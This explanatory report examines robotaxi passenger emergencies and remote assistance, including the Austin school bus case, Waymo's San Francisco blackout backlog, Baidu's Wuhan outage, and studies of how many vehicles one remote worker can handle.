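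Passengers may still need a way to stop the car at once, for example if they smell smoke or see that the car is about to drive into floodwater. A pull-over button is least useful when the driving software is the problem, because the same software has to find the stopping place and steer to it. Support staff may also be too slow. Waymo says its staff typically answer calls within 60 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in that time.

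Mike Johns had a milder version of this problem in Phoenix, when his Waymo kept circling a car park on the way to the airport. Fortune (2025) reported that a support agent spoke to him through the speakers but could do little to stop the car, and that Johns wondered whether he should jump into the driver's seat. According to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), he eventually fixed the problem himself, and Waymo put the delay at five minutes and refunded the fare. Nobody was hurt, but neither Johns nor the agent could stop the car right away.

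The passenger knows best what is happening inside the car, but the software usually has more information about the traffic. It therefore makes sense for the passenger to decide whether to end the trip and for the car to select where to stop. The immediate stop should have a separate control that is easy to recognise, hard to trigger by accident and ideally independent of the software that selects the route. Of the three designs, Tesla's lever comes closest to this, but the car still determines whether it stops in the lane or pulls over.

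### Should passengers get out of a stopped car?

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. The Republic describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and left.

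Another passenger, Lu, was stopped on an elevated ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides. He told reporters that he had been trapped for nearly two hours. In a video he gave to City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*), his calls for help through the car's screen were repeatedly cut off. A police officer quoted by Gulf Daily News said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid of the traffic and called the police. Staying inside could also be dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind, though the police reported no injuries.

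Passengers therefore need more than a door that opens. Lu needed someone to tell him whether to stay and someone to slow the traffic so that he could leave.

After a power cut in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco, California's regulator asked the company whether the cars had contained passengers and how those people got out. Waymo (2026) described its general practice but gave no number of passengers. The company tells people to stay seated with their belts on, but they "can exercise their judgment to leave the vehicle". When the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, support staff contact the passengers without waiting for a call.

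Waymo's policy is more sensible than a flat order to stay, because the passenger may notice smoke or an approaching crowd before anyone else does. But on its help page for interrupted rides, Waymo tells passengers to stay in the car and mentions leaving only for an urgent need after a collision. It also promises that roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger on. Passengers can judge well only if they know that they are free to leave, which side of the car is safer and how long help will really take. They can't know how long it will take if the screen keeps showing a five-minute wait.

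### When the danger is another person

Passengers whose car is being followed or surrounded need something other than a pull-over button. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that Waymo advises them to call 911 through the app (which also alerts support staff), speak to support, or change the destination. According to Waymo's safety plan, passengers may also be able to sound the horn, and the car can play a warning that the authorities are coming.

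Changing the destination helps only if the car can leave. A car that avoids hitting pedestrians will also wait for one who is blocking it on purpose, and Waymo warns that its vehicle may not move until the police arrive. A taxi driver could reverse away or argue with the person. Letting a robotaxi push through a crowd would endanger innocent people, so a better remedy is probably a support agent who answers immediately and can help the car find another way out.

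Staff can also stop a car against its passengers' wishes. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Under the safety plan, support staff who observe potentially criminal behaviour end the trip and call 911.

Staff use the cabin cameras both to help passengers and to monitor them, so passengers can't easily have the help without the surveillance. The companies differ in how much they record. Zoox's camera runs at all times, and staff watch and listen live when they think it necessary. Tesla says its cars send it audio linked to an account only when a passenger asks for support or the car detects a safety event. A passenger who has collapsed can't ask for support, so limiting recording to requests would exclude some of the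 people who most need help.

### Passengers who don't wake up

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

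Emergency crews in Austin call these incidents "sleepers". There were 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, though San Francisco would not release its figures. If the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

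That percentage, about three people in 99 calls, does not make the calls unreasonable, because a needless call occupies a crew for a while but a missed heart attack can kill. The companies do not publish figures on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies, so it is impossible to say how many calls are made per trip or how many sleepers staff wake without help.

Making the city send the first person to check on an unresponsive passenger is harder to justify. A taxi driver would shout at the passenger or shake them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies lose the incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it, and that local governments are subsidising the industry in this way. Waymo already sends its own roadside staff to stranded cars. It could also send them to unresponsive passengers who are visibly breathing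 and show no other sign of illness, and call 911 for the rest. Better cabin sensors would let Waymo confirm that more passengers are breathing and call 911 less often.

Kasendar himself was pleased. He paid no more than his original $8 fare and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo.

### Help that has nothing to do with driving

Taxi drivers also carry bags, find passengers waiting at the wrong door and help people in and out of the car. Some disabled passengers cannot travel without this help.

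Software and remote staff can replace some of the help a driver gives. Waymo's app works with screen readers and can sound the horn so that a blind passenger can find the car. Support agents can also look through the car's cameras and guide the person towards it. During the ride, an optional setting explains aloud what the car is doing, such as why it is giving way. Without these explanations, a blind passenger who feels the car stop has no way to tell whether it is waiting for a pedestrian or has broken down. For deaf passengers, the screens show spoken trip updates as text.

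Remote staff cannot push a wheelchair up a ramp. Waymo's *Accessibility features* states that the company's wheelchair-accessible vehicles have human drivers, who help passengers get in and out and secure the chair. Zoox's manual and Tesla's guide provide for folded wheelchairs, which suits only people who can move to an ordinary seat. Tesla passengers may also need someone to lift the chair into the boot.

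Getting out in an emergency can be harder still. If a Cybercab loses power, the passenger must pull the lever firmly upwards, push the door open and hold it, and Tesla warns that the door may be heavy. In a Zoox, the passenger has to pull a handle and push the door at the same time. Someone with one usable arm might be unable to open either door. The companies tell such passengers to contact support, but an agent on the phone can't physically help them with the door.

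### What an employee on board adds

Companies usually put staff on board while they are testing a service. Under the Texas guide to Zoox (2025) test vehicles, the safety operator monitors the vehicle, takes control if necessary and deals with the emergency services at the scene. On test rides with MOIA, Volkswagen's shuttle company, passengers have an SOS/Stop button that connects them to a control centre, and the safety driver also helps. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* warns that passengers who misuse the button may be excluded from the trial. The warning discourages pranks, but it may also make a nervous passenger hesitate to press the button.

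Two incidents with Tesla's early robotaxis show how much depends on what the employee on board does. In the first, the car was pulling over to drop off its passenger and failed to recognise that a delivery lorry was reversing into the same space. The safety monitor prevented a collision by tapping "Stop In Lane" on the screen, according to Futurism. A remote worker could not have stepped in quickly enough. InsideEVs describes the second incident, in which a car kept looping round a car park while the monitor in the front seat did nothing. The passenger called support after the sixth loop, and a remote agent eventually stopped the car.

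The monitor may have had orders not to intervene unless there was danger, but the passenger still had to phone for help even though an employee was within arm's reach. Monitors can also stop paying attention, as the operator did in the Uber crash in Tempe. A monitor who has to watch the road can't look after a sick passenger, whereas an attendant with no part in the driving can.

Driverless railways have operated for decades both with and without staff on every train. On London's Docklands Light Railway, computers drive the trains, but each carries an attendant who operates the doors and can drive if the automation fails. On Copenhagen's metro, stewards move around the network, so a train may have no staff on board.

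Trains can manage without an attendant more easily than cars because the operator controls the track. Controllers can stop the train behind and switch off the current, but a robotaxi company has no such control over the traffic around its car. When a passenger raises the alarm, many metro trains continue to the next platform, where people can get out and help can reach them. A robotaxi's pull-over button is also meant to bring passengers to a safe stopping place, but on a metro that place is known beforehand.

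The attendant matters most when a train can't reach a platform. Passengers may have to walk along the track or a narrow walkway, and they must not step out until the current is off. An attendant can explain the delay, keep people inside and lead them out as soon as the control room agrees. On an unattended train, the control room has to do this over the loudspeakers until staff arrive. If passengers lose patience and climb out by themselves, controllers may have to stop other trains nearby, which strands more people. A wheelchair user who can't take the walkway has to wait for rescuers or for another train to move the broken one.

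## How do remote staff help a driverless vehicle, and how reliable is their help?

Remote staff mostly answer questions or suggest a path, while the car's software does the driving. Large robotaxi fleets rely on this help every day, but the companies do not publish how often their cars need it or how often the answers are wrong. In Austin, a car drove past a stopped school bus after remote staff gave a wrong answer.

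### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies, which he published together starting with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), describe much the same process.

Suppose cones block a robotaxi's usual lane at a hotel entrance, a situation similar to an example in Motional's letter from its own robotaxis. The car stops and sends a remote worker a view of the scene with a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round the blockage. Before the car moves, its software checks the suggestion against current sensor data and can accept or reject it. The worker is then free to help another car.

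At Waymo, each request goes to an available worker certified for that kind of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or needs cleaning, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says the car solves the vast majority of requests before the worker replies, and sometimes requests help even when it could confidently carry on. When a worker replies, the exchange takes seconds on average.

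The car's final check of a suggested path can prevent a collision. In a case Waymo describes, a remote worker suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter. The car waited for the cyclist to pass, backed up to make room, and rejoined the road.

If nobody answers or the connection fails, the vehicle has to reach a safe state without help. Aurora says its driverless lorries would do something like pull off the motorway. Motional may send staff to a car that remote workers can't get moving.

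The software also has to interpret the worker's advice as the worker intended. "Go round it" is clear enough to a human driver, but guidance for a driverless car must specify which side to pass on and whether the car may cross a solid line. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless vehicles that get stuck, therefore calls for a formal way of expressing guidance. In many of the incidents it covers, first responders had to contact the remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand.

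### Advising, driving and the jobs in between

Most of the seven companies say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles, but Tesla's can as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, a remote worker can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

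Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that is similar. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The distinction between advice and driving leaves out much of what remote staff do. Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, worked with the journalist Junko Yoshida on a broader scheme, as he explains in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* The table uses the six roles from Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. People on site can also fill each role.

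| Role | What the remote person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls the steering, the speed or both | Driving a stuck car out of a junction |
| Supervisor | Watches the vehicle and steps in when necessary | Pressing an emergency stop |
| Decider | Answers a question or approves a plan | Telling the car whether a light is red |
| Responder | Works out what to do after something has gone wrong | Dealing with the police after a crash |
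| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | Waiting for the next request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Deciding whether a warning means the trip must end |

A supervisor has to notice trouble, whereas a decider acts only after the car sends a request for help. Waymo says its remote workers do not monitor cars, so they are mainly deciders and responders, and none of them would be watching if the software misjudged the road and failed to detect its error.

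The companies and Koopman disagree about whether deciders have a safety role. The industry consortium's guidance states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as driving. Koopman replies that recognising a traffic light or a school bus is part of driving. He argues that a worker affects safety whenever a different answer would make the car behave differently, and he sees no point in asking for answers that make no difference. Such answers can still be useful, because Motional also uses the plans its workers review to train its software. This doesn't weaken his main argument, since the companies plainly expect some answers to change what the car does.

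### What the companies told Senator Markey

The information in the table comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the worker.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
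|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | US | 200 ms |
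| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | US | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that they have not passed an American driving test and that foreign data-protection laws may apply. Waymo replies that it trains the workers in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

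Remote staff need to know the local traffic rules, which differ between countries. In many countries, for example, drivers don't have to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. But a driving licence is only rough evidence of whether someone can judge an unfamiliar scene on a screen within seconds. Testing every worker on the rules of the cities they serve, with recorded scenes from those streets, would be more useful.

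Working conditions also vary. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours a day, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters do not show how error rates change over a shift, so it is hard to tell whether 12 hours is too long. Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025. The audit confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's recommended practices, which is reassuring about its procedures but is little evidence of how many answers were wrong.

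All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. May Mobility argued that the figures are not comparable between companies, and Waymo said that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. They have a point, because a request may only be about a dirty seat. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which would exclude such requests. Several companies review samples of their workers' decisions, so they could publish an error rate too.

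The letters include only one detailed trend. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become much better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show that they ask for help less often overall, because other kinds of requests may have increased.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote help played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, treated the information as confidential. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios) reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation. No federal standards cover this work, although California has its own rules.

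### How much does a delay matter?

When someone drives a car remotely, there is a delay while the picture reaches them and another while their command travels back. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so a delay of 150 milliseconds each way adds 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

The table uses Waymo's median one-way and round-trip delays, assuming both directions take equally long. Waymo doesn't drive its cars remotely, so the higher speeds show what would happen if a company with similar connections did.

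| Speed | 150 ms (US, one way) | 250 ms (abroad, one way) | 300 ms (US, both ways) | 500 ms (abroad, both ways) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 5.4 m | 9.0 m | 10.8 m | 18.1 m |

Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver keeps correcting for a position the car has already left. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which concluded that a remote person could safely take over only below about 10 mph or once the vehicle had pulled over. Tesla's speed limit is consistent with this.

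The scene around a stopped car can change while it waits for remote help. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 35 centimetres during a connection delay of 250 milliseconds, but 14 metres if the worker takes ten seconds to answer. The worker's thinking time therefore matters much more than the connection delay, and the software has to check the road again before the car moves.

Markey's office worries that May Mobility's worst delay, half a second, may be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. The office is right that nobody has established a safe limit on delay for remote assistance. But no worker could look at the scene and reply within half a second, so a car that needs advice that quickly to avoid a crash would be unsafe even with a faster connection. A long interruption is more serious than a half-second delay because it can leave the car waiting in a traffic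 lane.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The Waymo car met the school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight and on a dry road. East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no central divider. The bus had stopped in the right-hand lane on the opposite side of the road.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which relies on video, three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it after the Waymo car stopped. The car then prompted its remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. Another vehicle passed in the lane next to the Waymo car before the worker wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind followed it.

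The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, misunderstood "active signals", or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. A split-second delay is an unlikely cause, because the bus was already loading and its arms were still out when the car drove off. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain the mistake.

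*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists what has to go right in such cases. The car must detect that it needs help, reduce the risk and reach a skilled person. That person must understand the scene and either have the authority to act or bring in someone who does. In Austin, the car stopped and reached a person, but that person misjudged the scene.

#### Why the car followed bad advice

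All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said it designed its system to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this with every software release. In Austin, however, Waymo's car acted on the incorrect answer it was given.

The companies' claim is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If a worker suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. In Austin the road ahead was clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing. The danger was that a child might cross. To allow for that, the software needed to establish whether the bus was loading, which was the question it had sent to the worker.

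A sensible system could still go wrong. Suppose a car stops for 1,000 buses that it can't classify and asks remote workers whether each bus has active signals. If 700 do, and workers answer 98% of the questions correctly, they will wrongly say "No" about 14 of the 700 and rightly say "No" about 294 of the other 300. A "No" should therefore lower the car's estimate of the chance of active signals from 70% to 14/308, or about 4.5%. Following the answer looks reasonable, yet the car would illegally pass 14 buses.

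Mistakenly waiting for a parked bus wastes a minute or so, but mistakenly passing a loading bus could kill a child. Waymo could therefore accept a single worker's "Yes" but require a second person to confirm a "No". If the two workers' mistakes were independent, the 14 errors would fall to about 0.3. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the stop arms fold in or the bus leaves, but it would then need some way to get past a bus that has broken down.

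We can't be sure the car would have stayed put without the worker's answer, since Waymo's recall had concerned software that could let a car pass a school bus after first stopping. The human drivers of the other five vehicles did no better that morning. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but police don't issue a citation for every violation. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how many of the school bus incidents involved a remote answer and how many of those answers were wrong.

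### How well do people do this work?

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml tested three ways of helping a car remotely. In a German laboratory, 18 people responded to requests from cars in six recorded traffic scenes by classifying an obstacle, drawing a path with a pen, or marking points for the car to follow. Classifying took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and marking points 36, though these differences could be due to chance. The participants found classifying the least demanding.

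The Austin worker similarly had to classify what the car had detected. Such questions are quick and easy to answer, but one wrong word can change what the car does. Nick and colleagues measured the time and effort people needed, but not whether their answers were right, so we can't tell from the study whether the easiest method is also the safest.

Colley and colleagues gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests for help from cars approaching motorway roadworks, with two minutes to guide them all through. As the number of requests rose from one to four, the average workload score rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Participants also kept cars waiting longer and left more requests unfinished.

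Participants did best when they could choose from paths the software had proposed. Drawing a path by hand was the most demanding method and left the most requests unfinished. This result supports letting the car propose a plan, as Motional does, but that works only if one of the proposals is good. The experiment had no transmission delay, and the participants were aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote control. A professional would probably be faster, but would have to deal with interruptions in the video.

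#### Watching cars is a different job

Some proposed services would have people continuously monitor several vehicles. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven or nine simulated cars on a large screen. Their only task was to spot the cars that needed help and pass them to a colleague.

Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to interfere when a car was doing fine. The paper's abstract states that people could temporarily handle nine without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's press release about the study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), describes a considerable drop at nine. Five is therefore the safer number to plan for. Participants took 13 seconds on average to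 respond, which is acceptable for a stationary car but much too slow to prevent a collision.

A second paper on the experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* by Bogg and Birrell (2026), examines what made people step in. Each car displayed a short message explaining why it had stopped. When the message included a request for help, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the car alone 94% of the time. They were also much more likely to step in the longer a car stood still. More than half of their needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, because the screen didn't show how boarding was going. A message such as "passenger still boarding" could prevent many of these.

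Bogg and Birrell also sometimes left out an amber warning that normally appeared after a car had stood still for ten seconds. Without it, people stepped in more often, whether or not the car needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The warning seems to have reassured people that the software had detected the stop.

People who rely this heavily on the car's messages may catch few of its mistakes. If the software fails to detect a problem, the person watching may miss it too, at least until the car has been stopped for a suspiciously long time.

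Better alerts may help remote staff monitor vehicles. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual alerts, vibration, and both together for people monitoring ground vehicles and drones. Vibration, with or without visual alerts, improved awareness compared with visual alerts alone and didn't add to the workload. But participants rated their own awareness, and those ratings may be inaccurate.

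#### What 43 cars per worker means

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per worker, compared with the five that people monitored comfortably in the experiment, but Waymo's workers only answer requests. To have people watch the whole fleet continuously at five cars each, Waymo would need 600 on duty.

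*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, mentions commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. The experiments give little support for such plans if the supervisor must watch for trouble, but 30 vehicles may be reasonable if the supervisor only waits for requests and the vehicles reliably detect when they need help.

A high ratio of cars to workers is also compatible with frequent requests for help. If each request takes 30 seconds, about as long as in the German laboratory, and workers spend half their time on requests, each worker could answer 60 an hour, and 70 workers could answer 4,200. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 miles an hour. The staff could therefore handle one request every 5.7 miles, or more frequent requests if each took less time.

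This is an estimate of what the staff could handle, and the real rate may be far lower. It also assumes that requests are spread evenly, which they are not during a power cut. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

Delivery robots that travel on pavements also get remote help. In *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, Rojas (2026) reports that the food delivery service Baemin's robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The figure comes from the operator, Woowa Brothers, after two years of commercial service, rather than from an independent study. Rojas cites it from The Korea Times.

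The percentage also measures distance, so it may understate how much help the robots need. The remaining 0.8% is eight metres per kilometre, about the width of a two-lane street, so a robot that needed someone to steer it across one such street every kilometre would still score 99.2%. Waiting ten minutes for help without moving would not lower the figure. The number of interventions per delivery and how long each one lasted would be more informative.

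Woowa Brothers reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original number, which Rojas does not give. Over the same period, the number of robots per operator rose from two or three to more than 20. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, these changes roughly cancel out, so an operator steps in about as many times a day as at the start but has much less time to follow what each robot is doing.

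## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

When many driverless vehicles need help at once, requests can arrive faster than remote staff can answer them, and cars that would normally wait a few seconds may block a street for much longer. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Emergency crews, who had far more calls than usual that evening, moved some of the cars themselves.

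### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. It then waits at the junction until someone answers.

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, give the times. Waymo submitted its account on 30 January 2026. The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), followed two weeks later. The transport agency wrote it with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

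| Time | Waymo | SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and cars cross the junctions without notable problems | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm dark signals rise well above normal, and answers slow down | |
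| 5:14–5:28 p.m. | | A stalled Waymo car stops an ambulance on its way to a call, and staff ask the hotline to have the car moved |
| 5:32–5:53 p.m. | | A Waymo car blocks a fire crew on its way to another fire, and a dispatcher waits on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park or recall its cars | Staff ask again when a field team will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

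The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, California's term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) mistakenly reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

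The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In seven of the incidents, stuck Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

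### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But firefighters had to move one soon after 2:20 p.m., and Lightsource mentions a resident who reported another at a dark junction at about 2:30. These accounts can all be true if a few cars got stuck early and the large backlog began at about 5 p.m., in which case Waymo had more than two hours' warning.

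The accounts also disagree about how many cars emergency crews took over and drove away. Waymo knew of two, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city believes its figure is too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars that were already stuck stayed where they were, and others still had to drive to a depot or find somewhere to park.

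Neither filing shows how long the cars blocked traffic. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so they total at least 53 hours, but the true figure could be several times higher. The 96% includes any car that eventually drove on, whether it waited three minutes or an hour. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first refused to give even the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret. Waymo later released the count voluntarily, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

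The filings also leave the cause of many stops unclear. Waymo points out some resulted from congestion or other people's driving, and the city admits it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. Neither filing reports what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance.

### How a queue builds up

A simple calculation shows how a fleet can get into this state. It uses hypothetical numbers because Waymo has not published how many remote workers were on duty that evening or how many requests they received.

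Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Waymo had roughly 70 workers on duty for its whole fleet in February 2026, so it is generous to assume that all of them are free to help San Francisco. Now suppose each of the 829 cars drives for four minutes, stops at a dark signal and asks for help. If every car got its answer in 30 seconds, it would ask once every 4.5 minutes, and together the cars would make 184 requests a minute. That is more than the workers can answer, so a queue forms.

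The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It settles at the length where cars ask exactly as fast as the staff can answer. If *R* is the average time from request to answer, each car asks once every 4 + *R* minutes, so

829/(4 + *R*) = 140, which gives *R* = 829/140 − 4 ≈ 1.9 minutes.

At any moment, about 270 cars (140 × 1.9) are standing still, a third of the fleet in the area. Workers are helping 70 of them, and the other 200 are in the queue. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

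| Change | Answers per minute, at most | Average response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 1.9 min | 270 |
| Each request takes a minute | 70 | 7.8 min | 550 |
| Cars drive 20 minutes between requests | 140 | 0.5 min | 20 |
| 100 workers instead of 70 | 200 | 0.5 min | 90 |

Doubling the length of each task quadruples the response time. The queue also appears quite suddenly. Staff can keep up as long as cars drive for at least 5.4 minutes between requests, but at four minutes, 200 cars are in the queue. A manager who sees prompt answers and busy staff may therefore have little idea how close the fleet is to a backlog.

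These are averages, and real requests come in bunches, so some cars would wait much longer. A long wait can also create more work because stopped cars block the ones behind them. Those cars may then request help too, in a scene that takes longer to understand.

Waymo's staff probably ran into trouble at a lower rate of requests than this. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith quotes a post in which Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had needed an answer and all of them had happened between 2:30 p.m. and the suspension, requests would have averaged about 34 a minute, a quarter of what the workers in the example can handle. Either far fewer workers were available, the requests took much longer than 30 seconds to answer, or they arrived in a short burst.

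Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offers another possible explanation, which he labels as speculation. Companies may have poor systems for sorting requests and assigning them to staff when there are more than the staff can handle. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. A staff member advising a car in the middle of such a jam can't get it moving until a colleague frees the car in front, so staff need to see the whole jam.

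### Failures with a shared cause

Companies can plan fairly easily for cars that get into trouble independently. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 829 cars has a 5% chance of needing help at a given moment. On average 41 will need it, with a standard deviation of √(829 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.3. A staff of 70 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so it will almost always be enough. But if a blackout raises every car's chance to 20%, about 166 cars will need help at once. Companies can't foresee this from ordinary days, because the calculation assumes that one car's trouble is unrelated to another's.

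A company can become more vulnerable to citywide events as its fleet grows. Independent requests for help even out across a larger fleet, so managers can safely keep fewer spare workers per car for normal days. That leaves fewer spare workers per car when a single event affects the whole city.

The backup arrangements may fail for the same reason as the cars. The San Francisco blackout also affected Waymo's facilities, while 911 calls rose by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%. Smith points out that if the blackout had disabled all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote assistance.

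At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, apparently because of a shared fault in the service itself. The trouble began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go service had more than 1,000 cars in the city. The Republic describes it as the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China. Police blamed a system failure. EVMagz reports that customer service staff mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not confirmed a cause.

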